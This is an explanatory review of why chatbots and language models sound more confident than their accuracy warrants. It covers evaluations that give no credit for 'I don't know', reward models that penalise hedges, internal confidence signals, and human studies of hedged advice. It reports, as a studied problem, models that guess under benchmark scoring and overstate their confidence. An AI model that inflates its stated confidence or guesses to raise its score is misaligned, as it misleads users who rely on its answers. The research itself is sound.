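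The leading bots search for news, and many average several forecasts and keep their probabilities away from 0% and 100%. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, their score against the professionals fell to −12.08. The good results therefore apply to carefully built systems, and a chatbot asked the same question once may do worse. *LEAP* (2026) compared forecasts made in a single pass with a method that starts from a prior probability and weighs the evidence piece by piece. The single-pass forecasts put most of the probability on one option and were sharply overconfident when it was wrong.

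Some bots' probabilities also did not match how often the events happened. Metaculus adjusted forecasts from two earlier quarterly tournaments with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into ones that better match the outcomes. This improved the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The gain is small and does not by itself show whether the bots had been too confident or too cautious.

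A model that forecasts world events well may still misjudge its own chances of success. The model in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* greatly overestimated its chances of settling open conjectures, even though it had chosen the problems itself.

### News that a model can look up

In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff compared the answers with their own and rated them on accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The timeliness rating included whether a chatbot recognised that its knowledge might be out of date.

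Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or failed to notice that a policy or figure had changed. If the rules changed last month, someone who relies on such an answer can lose a benefit or a right. A user who asks only once also wouldn't discover that the same chatbot gives a different answer the next day.

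Several chatbots also stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to the whole country. Leaving out this limit makes the answer sound more certain than it should, even when the information is current.

Web search should help with stale answers, and it clearly improves forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. But when Lu tried the search service Perplexity before choosing another news source, it sometimes returned articles several years old. These often confused the models even when they could see the publication date. An outdated article can look like evidence for something that is no longer true, which may lead a model to state it confidently.

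Models with access to news can also misjudge what has already happened. Builders of forecasting bots report that their bots sometimes treat an open question as settled and submit a nearly certain forecast. Metaculus guards against this by including today's date in the prompt for its own bots, along with a statement that the conditions for settling the question "have not yet been satisfied". It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Ordinary chatbot users would rarely think to add any of this.

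Models can also give a wrong answer when a correct source is on the web. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false online claims when asked about them, both before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims. This is a different problem from an old training cutoff, since the claims were recent.

There is less evidence on how often chatbots hedge when they get such questions wrong. One of the few tests to count hedges is the *Columbia Journalism Review* test of March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify news articles that a search could find. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. At least 64% of its unhedged responses were therefore wrong, even if every hedge was on a wrong answer. OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since then, so these figures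 describe the product of early 2025.

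## Why do models sound surer than they should?

A model may get an obscure or recent fact wrong because it lacks the information, but that doesn't explain why it sounds sure when it could say that it doesn't know. Researchers have looked for the cause in the tests developers use, people's ratings of answers, the way a model computes its stated confidence, and the text it first learned from.

### Tests that reward guessing

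*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models with students who guess in an exam because a blank answer scores zero. Take a test of 100 questions with four options each, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that can answer only 60 of the questions scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the rest. If it guesses at random on the other 40, it gets about ten right and scores about 70, because the 30 or so wrong answers lose no points.

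If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guesses gain ten points and lose 30. The guessing model now scores 40, and the honest one still scores 60. For a chance p of being right and a penalty of L points,

expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then raises the average score only if the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. A model that has narrowed the options down to two has a 50% chance of being right, so a guess scores zero on average at a penalty of one point and loses a point on average at a penalty of three. With no penalty, guessing raises the average score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

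Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten influential tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

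They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, told that only right answers earn credit | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of the normal GPT-5 mini, although o4-mini makes almost four times as many errors. The last row suggests that declining was usually the better choice for GPT-5 mini. When the instructions made it answer nearly everything, only about 9% of the additional answers were right.

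Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold a response if the two answers disagreed. The wrong-answer figures below were calculated from the published scores.

| | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
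| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only seven fewer right ones, but it would still have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks models by right answers alone.

The arithmetic proves that such tests reward guessing, but not that they made today's models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues argue that the incentive shapes models because developers use test scores to choose their data and methods. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training two models that differed only in the scoring rule.

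Their own experiment also suggests that the incentive is only part of the cause. They told the four models how much credit "I don't know" would earn, in amounts equivalent to penalties of one, three and nine points for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but all four scored below zero at the two higher penalties. This means that, of the questions each model answered, it got fewer than 75% right at a penalty of three points and fewer than 90% right at nine. The models were answering questions they should have declined under the stated rules. Either the instructions did not overcome a tendency to guess, or the models overestimated their chances of being right.

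The argument also better explains why models fail to decline questions than why they state high percentages. A multiple-choice test gives the same point for the right letter whether the model adds "30% confident" or "100% confident", so the model has no reason either to state its confidence accurately or to exaggerate it.

### How people's ratings become a reward

Ratings could push the wording itself towards confidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. They can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual training method assumes that

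Pr(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model scores answer A two points higher than answer B, it predicts an 88% chance that raters prefer A. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned to give lower scores to answers containing "I think", the chatbot learns to avoid the phrase, even when it is warranted.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an open reward model on answers about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, firm ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. By the formula above, the average plain answer would be preferred to the average hedged one 99.7% of the time.

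The raters' choices were much less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues searched four of the data sets behind that reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Firm wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). The raters therefore slightly preferred answers without hedges but showed no preference for emphatic certainty.

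The counts don't establish what Zhou and colleagues call a human bias against uncertainty. The tests of unprompted hedging found that hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, so raters who simply chose the more accurate answer would also reject hedged answers more often. Showing a bias would require comparing texts that differ only in the hedge.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) later made that kind of comparison with reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took answers that people had sorted into better and worse, and attached a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the same answer higher when it came with a high confidence score. This is reasonable for the better answers, but the reward models did the same for the worse ones.

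Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated the test with hedges on five reward models. One was the model that Zhou and colleagues had used, and another led RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models. Each compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". An ideal reward model would rank the four possible answers in this order:

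1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five models ranked wrong direct answers above wrong hedged ones, the reverse of the intended order. They also often ranked a wrong direct answer above a right hedged one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when it was the hedged one.

Reward models' preference for direct answers seems to be largely a reaction to wording. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal state that distinguished hedged from direct answers, and removed it. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty for hedging had not been helping them identify good answers. After the removal, each model preferred direct wording on questions where it could pick out the right answer, and hedged wording when it could not.

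Fein and colleagues did not train any chatbots with these rewards, so their results alone can't show that chatbots pick up the bias. Leng and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Ordinary training with a reward model generally made them more accurate on six sets of questions, but it worsened both the calibration and the discrimination of their stated confidence. When the researchers corrected the reward model's bias toward high confidence and trained again with the same requests, calibration was better than with the uncorrected reward model. This comparison is the best evidence that a biased reward causes overconfidence, because only the reward model differed between the two runs.

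Comparisons of finished models support the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues found that early GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they used firm wording before human-feedback training, but used firm wording more often afterwards. However, all the reward models in these experiments are open. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on the rewards used to train ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and those models may have had other training that counteracts the effect.

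### Two signals inside the model

A model could also have the information it needs but fail to use it when it states its confidence. Miao and Ungar examined this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, using versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. Then they fitted a linear formula to predict this success rate from the model's internal state, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

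On new questions, the formula for accuracy explained 55% of the variation and the formula for stated confidence explained 85%. Each formula corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two formulas' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the internal state in the direction linked to a likely error barely changes the stated confidence by itself.

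To test whether the confidence direction has any effect, Miao and Ungar added different amounts of it to the model's internal state while the model was stating its confidence. Mistral's average stated confidence on maths problems was normally 65%, but it fell to 23% with the strongest push down and rose to 99% with the strongest push up. They then used the accuracy formula to predict the model's chance of answering each problem correctly, and chose the push that should make the model state that percentage.

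| | ECE, normal | ECE, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar conclude that models are poorly calibrated because they fail to read out a signal, not because they lack knowledge. The steering test supports the first claim, since the models could state suitable percentages once something supplied them. The evidence does not fully support the second, because the accuracy formula was trained on problems of the same kind with known outcomes, and the model had no such help. Yax and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar kinds of question, predictions of this sort miss the errors a model makes every time.

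The right angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on how the directions are calculated. Miao and Ungar calculated them a second way, by comparing average internal states for high and low confidence and for high and low accuracy. The cosine was then as high as 0.26 when they asked the model only for its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when they asked for confidence and a solution together. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But in the combined request they told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and they measured its internal state before it had written anything. Reasoning that the model had not yet written can hardly be the whole explanation.

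*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in another small model, Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 57% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly but stated nearly maximum confidence 98% of the time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554, while a linear formula applied to its internal state reached 0.805.

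If the two signals are unrelated, that would explain why stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, but not why it is usually too high, since a number unrelated to accuracy could just as easily be too low. Human feedback also can't have caused the separation between the signals, at least in Qwen2.5-7B, because Miao and Ungar found it in the base version, which had learned only from text.

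Later training may raise the confidence that models state. Base versions of Llama and Qwen stated average confidence between 45% and 67% across four sets of questions, while the versions trained to follow instructions averaged about 88%. But Mistral's two versions hardly differed, and this kind of training involves more than human feedback.

### When the model computes its confidence

According to Cacioli's summary, a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues found that models compute their confidence automatically while they write the answer, store it at positions next to the answer, and retrieve it when they have to state a percentage. The stored information predicted the stated confidence better than next-word probabilities alone did. If these findings hold, models don't simply make up the percentage when asked.

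That seems to conflict with Xia and colleagues' finding that the percentage depends little on the answer. Miao and Ungar also cite Seo and colleagues, who identify this independence as a cause of overconfidence. Both findings could be true if what the model stores near the answer mostly reflects how hard the question looks. None of these studies tested that explanation.

Cacioli also reports that Zhao and colleagues identified circuits, or groups of connected components, that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. This would help explain why the errors lean towards too much confidence, which the right angle does not explain. It would not show how the circuits arose. A biased reward could have strengthened them, but showing that would require following the same circuits through training.

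### Do models copy the tone of their training text?

People who write reference works usually state facts without hedging because they have looked them up. A model that learns from such text may pick up this style without having the facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The model's answers varied widely, which suggests high uncertainty, but each reply gave only a date.

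*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a mathematical argument for part of this idea. A base model learns to match the text it has seen, including how often that text gives a date and how often it says the date is unknown. It will therefore give dates even for people whose birthdays it never saw. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text provides an estimate of how common such cases are. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors and contains many admissions of ignorance.

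The proof covers false statements but not tone. It also applies only to base models, since later training can teach a model to decline to answer. The idea that a finished chatbot's unhedged style comes from its training text is still conjecture.

Zhou and colleagues found that base models hedged more often than they used firm wording, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the idea that models take their confidence from their training text. But their prompts explicitly asked for expressions of certainty or doubt, so the result may not show how often base models would make plain statements, which contain neither. A better test would train two models on the same facts, one from text that hedges doubtful claims and one from text that states everything flatly, and compare their answers before any training on human feedback.

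## Which study found that medium hedging earns the most trust, and what did it show?

*Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper by Xu, Song and Lee in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, found that medium hedging did better than low or high hedging on all its measures of trust, satisfaction and performance, whatever the model's accuracy. The experiment had 156 participants and used the word game Codenames to simulate how a language model helps people make decisions. The result suggests that people like some hedging better than almost none, although reward models score hedged answers lower than direct ones.

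In Codenames, players see 25 words. A teammate who knows which of them are targets gives a one-word hint and the number of words it refers to, and the players guess. *Comparing Trust in Large Language Models using the game Codenames* (van Schelven, 2026), a Leiden bachelor's thesis that used the same game, gives the example hint "SKY (3)". It points to MOON, SUN and NIGHT, but it also fits TELESCOPE, which is the "assassin" on that board, and anyone who picks the assassin loses the game. Even a good player can rarely be certain what a hint means.

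Xu and colleagues used a between-groups design, so each participant saw only one condition and couldn't compare a moderately unsure model with a very sure one. Their project page gives "I'm sure that" and "It could be" as typical model phrases. It doesn't include effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large the advantage of medium hedging was. It also omits the wording of the three levels, the model's accuracy rates and the questions used to measure trust.

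If the low level used phrases like "I'm sure that", Xu and colleagues compared medium hedging with emphatic certainty, not with the plain statements that models usually make. People distinguish emphatic certainty from plain statements, as the raters did in the study by Tao and colleagues. Medium hedging could therefore earn more trust than "I'm sure that" without earning more than a plain answer, and the project page mentions no group that saw plain answers.

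The page also describes the medium level as "expressed in plain text", which probably means only that the model expressed its uncertainty in words. If it means that medium answers contained neither a hedge nor a strengthener, then plain statements earned the most trust, and the study would provide little support for hedging.

Medium hedging scored highest at every level of accuracy, but the qualitative findings were less uniform. Xu and colleagues report that users noticed differences in the model's uncertainty when its accuracy varied, and that the numerical measures did not fully capture this. They recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but give priority to accuracy, especially for difficult tasks or weak models.

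### How large an effect could the study detect?

If the 156 participants divided evenly among the three levels of hedging, each group had 52 people. That is enough to work out the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, where "reliably" means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. For two groups of n people, in standard deviations,

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

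The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and adding 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%. With 52 people per group, the smallest true difference that has an 80% chance of reaching significance is 0.55 standard deviations, or about two thirds of a point on a seven-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

Supporting claims about accuracy requires more participants. If accuracy also varied between participants, with a high and a low level, there would be six groups of 26.

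| Question | People per group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Does medium hedging beat another level overall? | 52 | 0.55 |
| Does it do so when the model is accurate? | 26 | 0.78 |
| Does its lead change with accuracy? | 26 | 1.10 |

Even if medium hedging's lead shrank by a full standard deviation when the model became more accurate, a study with such a design would miss the change about a quarter of the time. The qualitative findings may therefore reflect a real effect of accuracy that was too small to show in the scores.

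Medium hedging's first place on all three measures is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If hedging had no effect, medium hedging would come first on any one measure a third of the time, and on all three one time in 27 if the measures were unrelated. But people who trust an assistant are usually satisfied with it too, so the measures are related, and the true chance is somewhere between one in 27 and one in three. The strength of the finding therefore depends on how large and statistically reliable the individual differences were.

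### Hedged advice from people

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied hedged advice between people for longer, often with larger samples. Their results strongly support the finding that medium hedging earns more trust than high hedging, but conflict on whether it also earns more trust than low hedging.

In *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Oba and Berger (2022) asked people to choose one of two articles to read. The first took longer for the same pay but came with a favourable comment, supposedly from an earlier participant. Only the wording of the comment varied. Each of the two experiments had 111 participants in three groups.

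| Comment on the longer article | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| First experiment: "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Second experiment: "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

Results were the same with a strong hedge ("I believe") as with the plain comment, but much worse with a weak hedge, so there was no peak in the middle. The match between "I believe" and the plain comment is uncertain, because with about 37 people per group, identical results are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points.

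Oba and Berger attribute the pattern to how confident the speaker seems. In a third experiment, 400 people read a recommendation for a product such as a blender. Those who read "arguably" or "I'd argue" rated the speaker as more confident than those who read "it feels like" or "it feels to me like". They also rated the recommendation as more persuasive (4.91 compared with 4.25 on a seven-point scale). Adding "I" or "me" also helped, which Oba and Berger attribute to the speaker taking responsibility for the claim. If persuasion depends on perceived confidence, low hedging should do at least as well as medium hedging.

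The effect of wording depends on who is speaking. People found a trusted mechanic more persuasive when the mechanic said a used car was "almost certainly" in good shape than when the mechanic used "it feels like" (4.88 compared with 4.53, a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations). When the speaker knew little about cars, the wording made no difference. A study with 52 people per group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect as large as the mechanic's, so hedging would need a considerably larger effect in Codenames for Xu and colleagues to detect it reliably.

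Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator?* describes the later published version of this research, in which seven studies found the same pattern. According to the article, strong, personal hedges put a speaker in a "communications sweet spot" because they persuade without inviting a backlash if things go wrong. The benefit was smaller when the speaker was a brand, since confidence then mattered less. A chatbot is a company's product but writes as "I", so it's unclear which result would apply.

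*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) provides stronger evidence that some uncertainty can be better than none. Its 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, separated how sure the adviser sounded from how certain the advice was, two things that a hedge usually combines. An unsure adviser began a prediction, such as a win for the Chicago Cubs baseball team, with "I am not sure, but I think". A confident adviser could still give uncertain advice, such as a 57% chance of a Cubs win, or a statement that the Cubs were "more likely" to win.

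People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later studied numerical forecasts. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it included a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true value), although the difference was not always significant.

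Medium hedging could benefit from the same preference for uncertain advice if its wording described the odds instead of the speaker's doubts. However, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably", one of the most common moderate hedges. The preference therefore doesn't extend to every way of expressing uncertainty, and whether it would predict Xu and colleagues' result depends on the exact phrases their model used.

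In three experiments reported by Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, while non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty. Karmarkar and Tormala argued that a mismatch between expertise and certainty surprises people and makes them pay attention. Tormala told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) that experts gained influence by expressing "minor doubts about their own opinion". If users see a language model as an expert, these findings would predict an advantage for a moderate hedge over none.

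The finding did not replicate in a larger test. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the second experiment, which used a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Sounding certain made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations. For non-experts the effect was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance. Across both groups, sounding certain increased persuasiveness by 0.18. This is a good reason not to use the 2010 experiments to explain the Codenames result.

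People also interpret confidence differently. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers were more expert. The difference disappeared when the situation itself seemed highly certain. An experiment with many reflective participants and an uncertain task could therefore find that trust peaks at medium hedging, while one with less reflective participants or a more certain task might not.

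### Why might medium hedging have won?

Medium hedging may earn the most trust because it signals honesty. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) describe experiments by Tenney and colleagues in which people read invented eyewitness testimony. A mistake badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to that of a witness who had sounded less sure. Codenames players see at once whether a guess was right, so they soon notice when a model that sounds sure is wrong.

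If that explanation is right, medium hedging should have its largest advantage over low hedging when the model is often wrong, and no advantage when the model is nearly always right. Xu and colleagues instead found that medium hedging did better regardless of accuracy. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive. Their more accurate model may still have made enough mistakes to give medium hedging an advantage, and a study of this size could easily miss a change in that advantage. A hedge may also make a good impression before anyone knows who was right. Gaertig and Simmons's participants rated advice about games that had not yet been played.

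The game itself may instead favour medium hedging. A hint such as SKY fits several words to different degrees, and only the person who gave it knows which ones were meant. Saying "I'm sure it's MOON" therefore overstates what a guesser can know, while constant hedging gives a player little to go on. A moderate hedge describes most guesses most accurately. Sports results are similarly uncertain, as are the forecasts for which reflective people preferred moderate confidence.

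If this explanation is right, the advantage of medium hedging should shrink or disappear on questions with a known answer, such as when the Suez Canal opened. That would fit UC Irvine (2025), which found that people's confidence in multiple-choice answers rose steadily as the model's wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure".

A third explanation is that users may find a very sure assistant pushy and a very unsure one tiresome, and so prefer one in between, without judging its honesty or the odds that it is right. Van Schelven's Leiden thesis offers some support. In it, 19 Dutch adults played Codenames three times, once each with an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic assistant. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave the hints under the same instructions each time, while separate instructions set the tone of its comments on the game. The players then ranked the assistants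 by usefulness.

| Assistant | Players who ranked it first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Optimistic | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Pessimistic | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The differences among the three assistants are statistically significant (p < 0.001), and van Schelven suggests that people may trust less extreme personalities more. Most of that result comes from the pessimistic assistant, which 15 of the 19 players ranked last. Fourteen players ranked the neutral assistant above the optimistic one, and five ranked it below. A sign test on that split gives a p-value of 0.06, so the evidence that the neutral assistant beats the optimistic one is much weaker than the evidence that both beat the pessimistic one.

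The thesis varied optimism as well as hedging, and the two are separate, since a pessimist can be gloomy about a game while giving a confident hint. Van Schelven called the third personality "Neutral/Analyst", and several players asked afterwards to see the reasoning behind the hints. Players may have liked this personality's analytical comments more than its moderate tone.

Van Schelven's players had to rank all three assistants they met, which can make the middle option look like a sensible compromise. That can't explain Xu and colleagues' result, because each of their participants saw only one condition. Those who saw the sure or unsure model would have had to find it unpleasant without comparing it with the others.

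None of the three accounts easily explains why players also performed best with medium hedging. Suppose a model's suggestions are right 80% of the time and a player's own guesses 50%. A player who follows every suggestion gets 80% right, and one who follows a random half gets 65%. If the model is right only 30% of the time, following every suggestion gives 30%, following half gives 40%, and ignoring them all gives 50%. If low hedging simply made people follow more suggestions and high hedging fewer, players would do best with low hedging when the model is good and with high hedging when it is bad, and medium hedging would come second in both cases.

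For medium hedging to produce the best performance with both models, players must have done more than follow an intermediate number of suggestions. They may have thought harder about each one and rejected more of the bad ones. Acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions could show whether they did, but the project page doesn't include any. Without those rates, the performance result is more surprising than the trust result and needs replication more.

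The experiment also doesn't support giving every answer a medium hedge. However much people like it, a hedge that never varies can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Varying confidence can also earn respect. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, and this could happen even if their average confidence fell. A between-groups experiment normally shows each participant only one level of hedging, so it leaves out this advantage.

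## Do other experiments on users agree?

Other experiments support Xu and colleagues' finding that people think less of a model that sounds very unsure. None of the main ones has found that a medium hedge leads to more trust than a confident answer. However, few tested a medium hedge. Some measured how likely people thought an answer was to be right, some measured whether people adopted it, and others measured whether people trusted the system or wanted to use it.

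### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers presented as coming from an invented search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were right.

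One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers picked the hedged answers at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
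|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the system's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges significantly affected every measure in the table except belief in the system's trustworthiness. People were less willing to use a system that repeatedly expressed uncertainty, but they did not rate its ability, integrity or goodwill any lower, so a questionnaire that covered only those beliefs would have missed the effect.

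Willingness to use the system fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The Codenames experiment may have had 52 people per group, and a study with groups that small would detect an effect of this size only about 40% of the time.

Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of impersonal hedges when they compared whole groups. This does not prove that impersonal hedges are weaker than first-person ones, because the two kinds differed significantly only in people's willingness to use the system. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, agreement was 84.7% for unhedged answers and 70.9% for hedged ones. Among those who saw first-person hedges, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not significant.

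First-person hedges like "I'm not sure" seem to have made people warier of the whole system, while impersonal ones like "It's unclear" seem to have made them warier only of the hedged answers. When the system was wrong and never hedged, people still got the question right 33% of the time. In the impersonal group, this rose to 48% when the wrong answer was hedged but stayed at 33% when it wasn't. In the first-person group, it rose to 52% when the wrong answer was hedged and 44% when it wasn't.

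Participants' explanations of the hedges support this reading. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the uncertainty to the system's limits, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. More people in the impersonal group blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. This difference could also explain why only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. However, the breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, and each figure in it is based on only a few answers per person.

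The gain in accuracy from first-person hedges also depends on how often the system was wrong. Half its answers were wrong, and the people who never saw them did best, so almost anything that made users ignore the system would have helped. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, the gain would have been about 3 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points for a system that is right half the time.

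Hedges can have a larger effect when they appear only on errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers added hedges to an AI partner's incorrect turns in a shared task, but not to its correct ones. People accepted 34% of the incorrect turns, compared with 59% without hedges, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on errors, and none of the changes in acceptance was significant.

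Hedges can also reduce people's confidence in their own judgement. Kim and colleagues' participants were less confident in their final answers after reading a hedged answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty in an experiment where 192 people answered hard medical questions with the model's help. Showing the model's uncertainty about each answer as a whole also reduced people's confidence in their own answers.

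Kim and colleagues did not test a medium hedge. They took their wording from Oba and Berger's work on persuasion, and phrases such as "it seems like" and "I would guess" resemble the weak hedges that persuaded few people there. Adding "I'm not sure" before these phrases makes them high hedging. The experiment therefore compares high hedging with plain statements, and a milder phrase such as "I think" might not have made people less willing to use the system.

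### How likely is this answer to be right?

The UC Irvine study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), is the clearest test of all three levels of hedging. The researchers showed people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. People's confidence rose steadily as the wording went from "not sure" to "sure".

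In the main experiment, 179 people judged 40 answers each. The models were instructed to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Each person saw a mixture of these styles, whereas each Codenames player saw only one level of hedging.

People rated "somewhat sure" answers as more likely to be right than "not sure" answers, and "sure" answers as more likely to be right than "somewhat sure" ones. This held for two models on multiple-choice questions and for a third on short-answer trivia. Each difference had a Bayes factor above 100, meaning the data were more than 100 times more likely if the wording made a difference than if it made none.

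The explanations differed in more than their opening phrase. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about a physics answer, it added a reason for doubt, that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. Some of the effect in longer answers may come from these added reasons. The answers without explanations don't have this problem because they contained only the phrase and the chosen option.

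People also trusted answers more when they came with a short explanation, and more still when the explanation was long, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their ratings was 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, where 0.5 is chance. A long answer with a medium hedge might therefore seem as reliable as a short answer with no hedge, so a fair test of hedging has to keep length constant.

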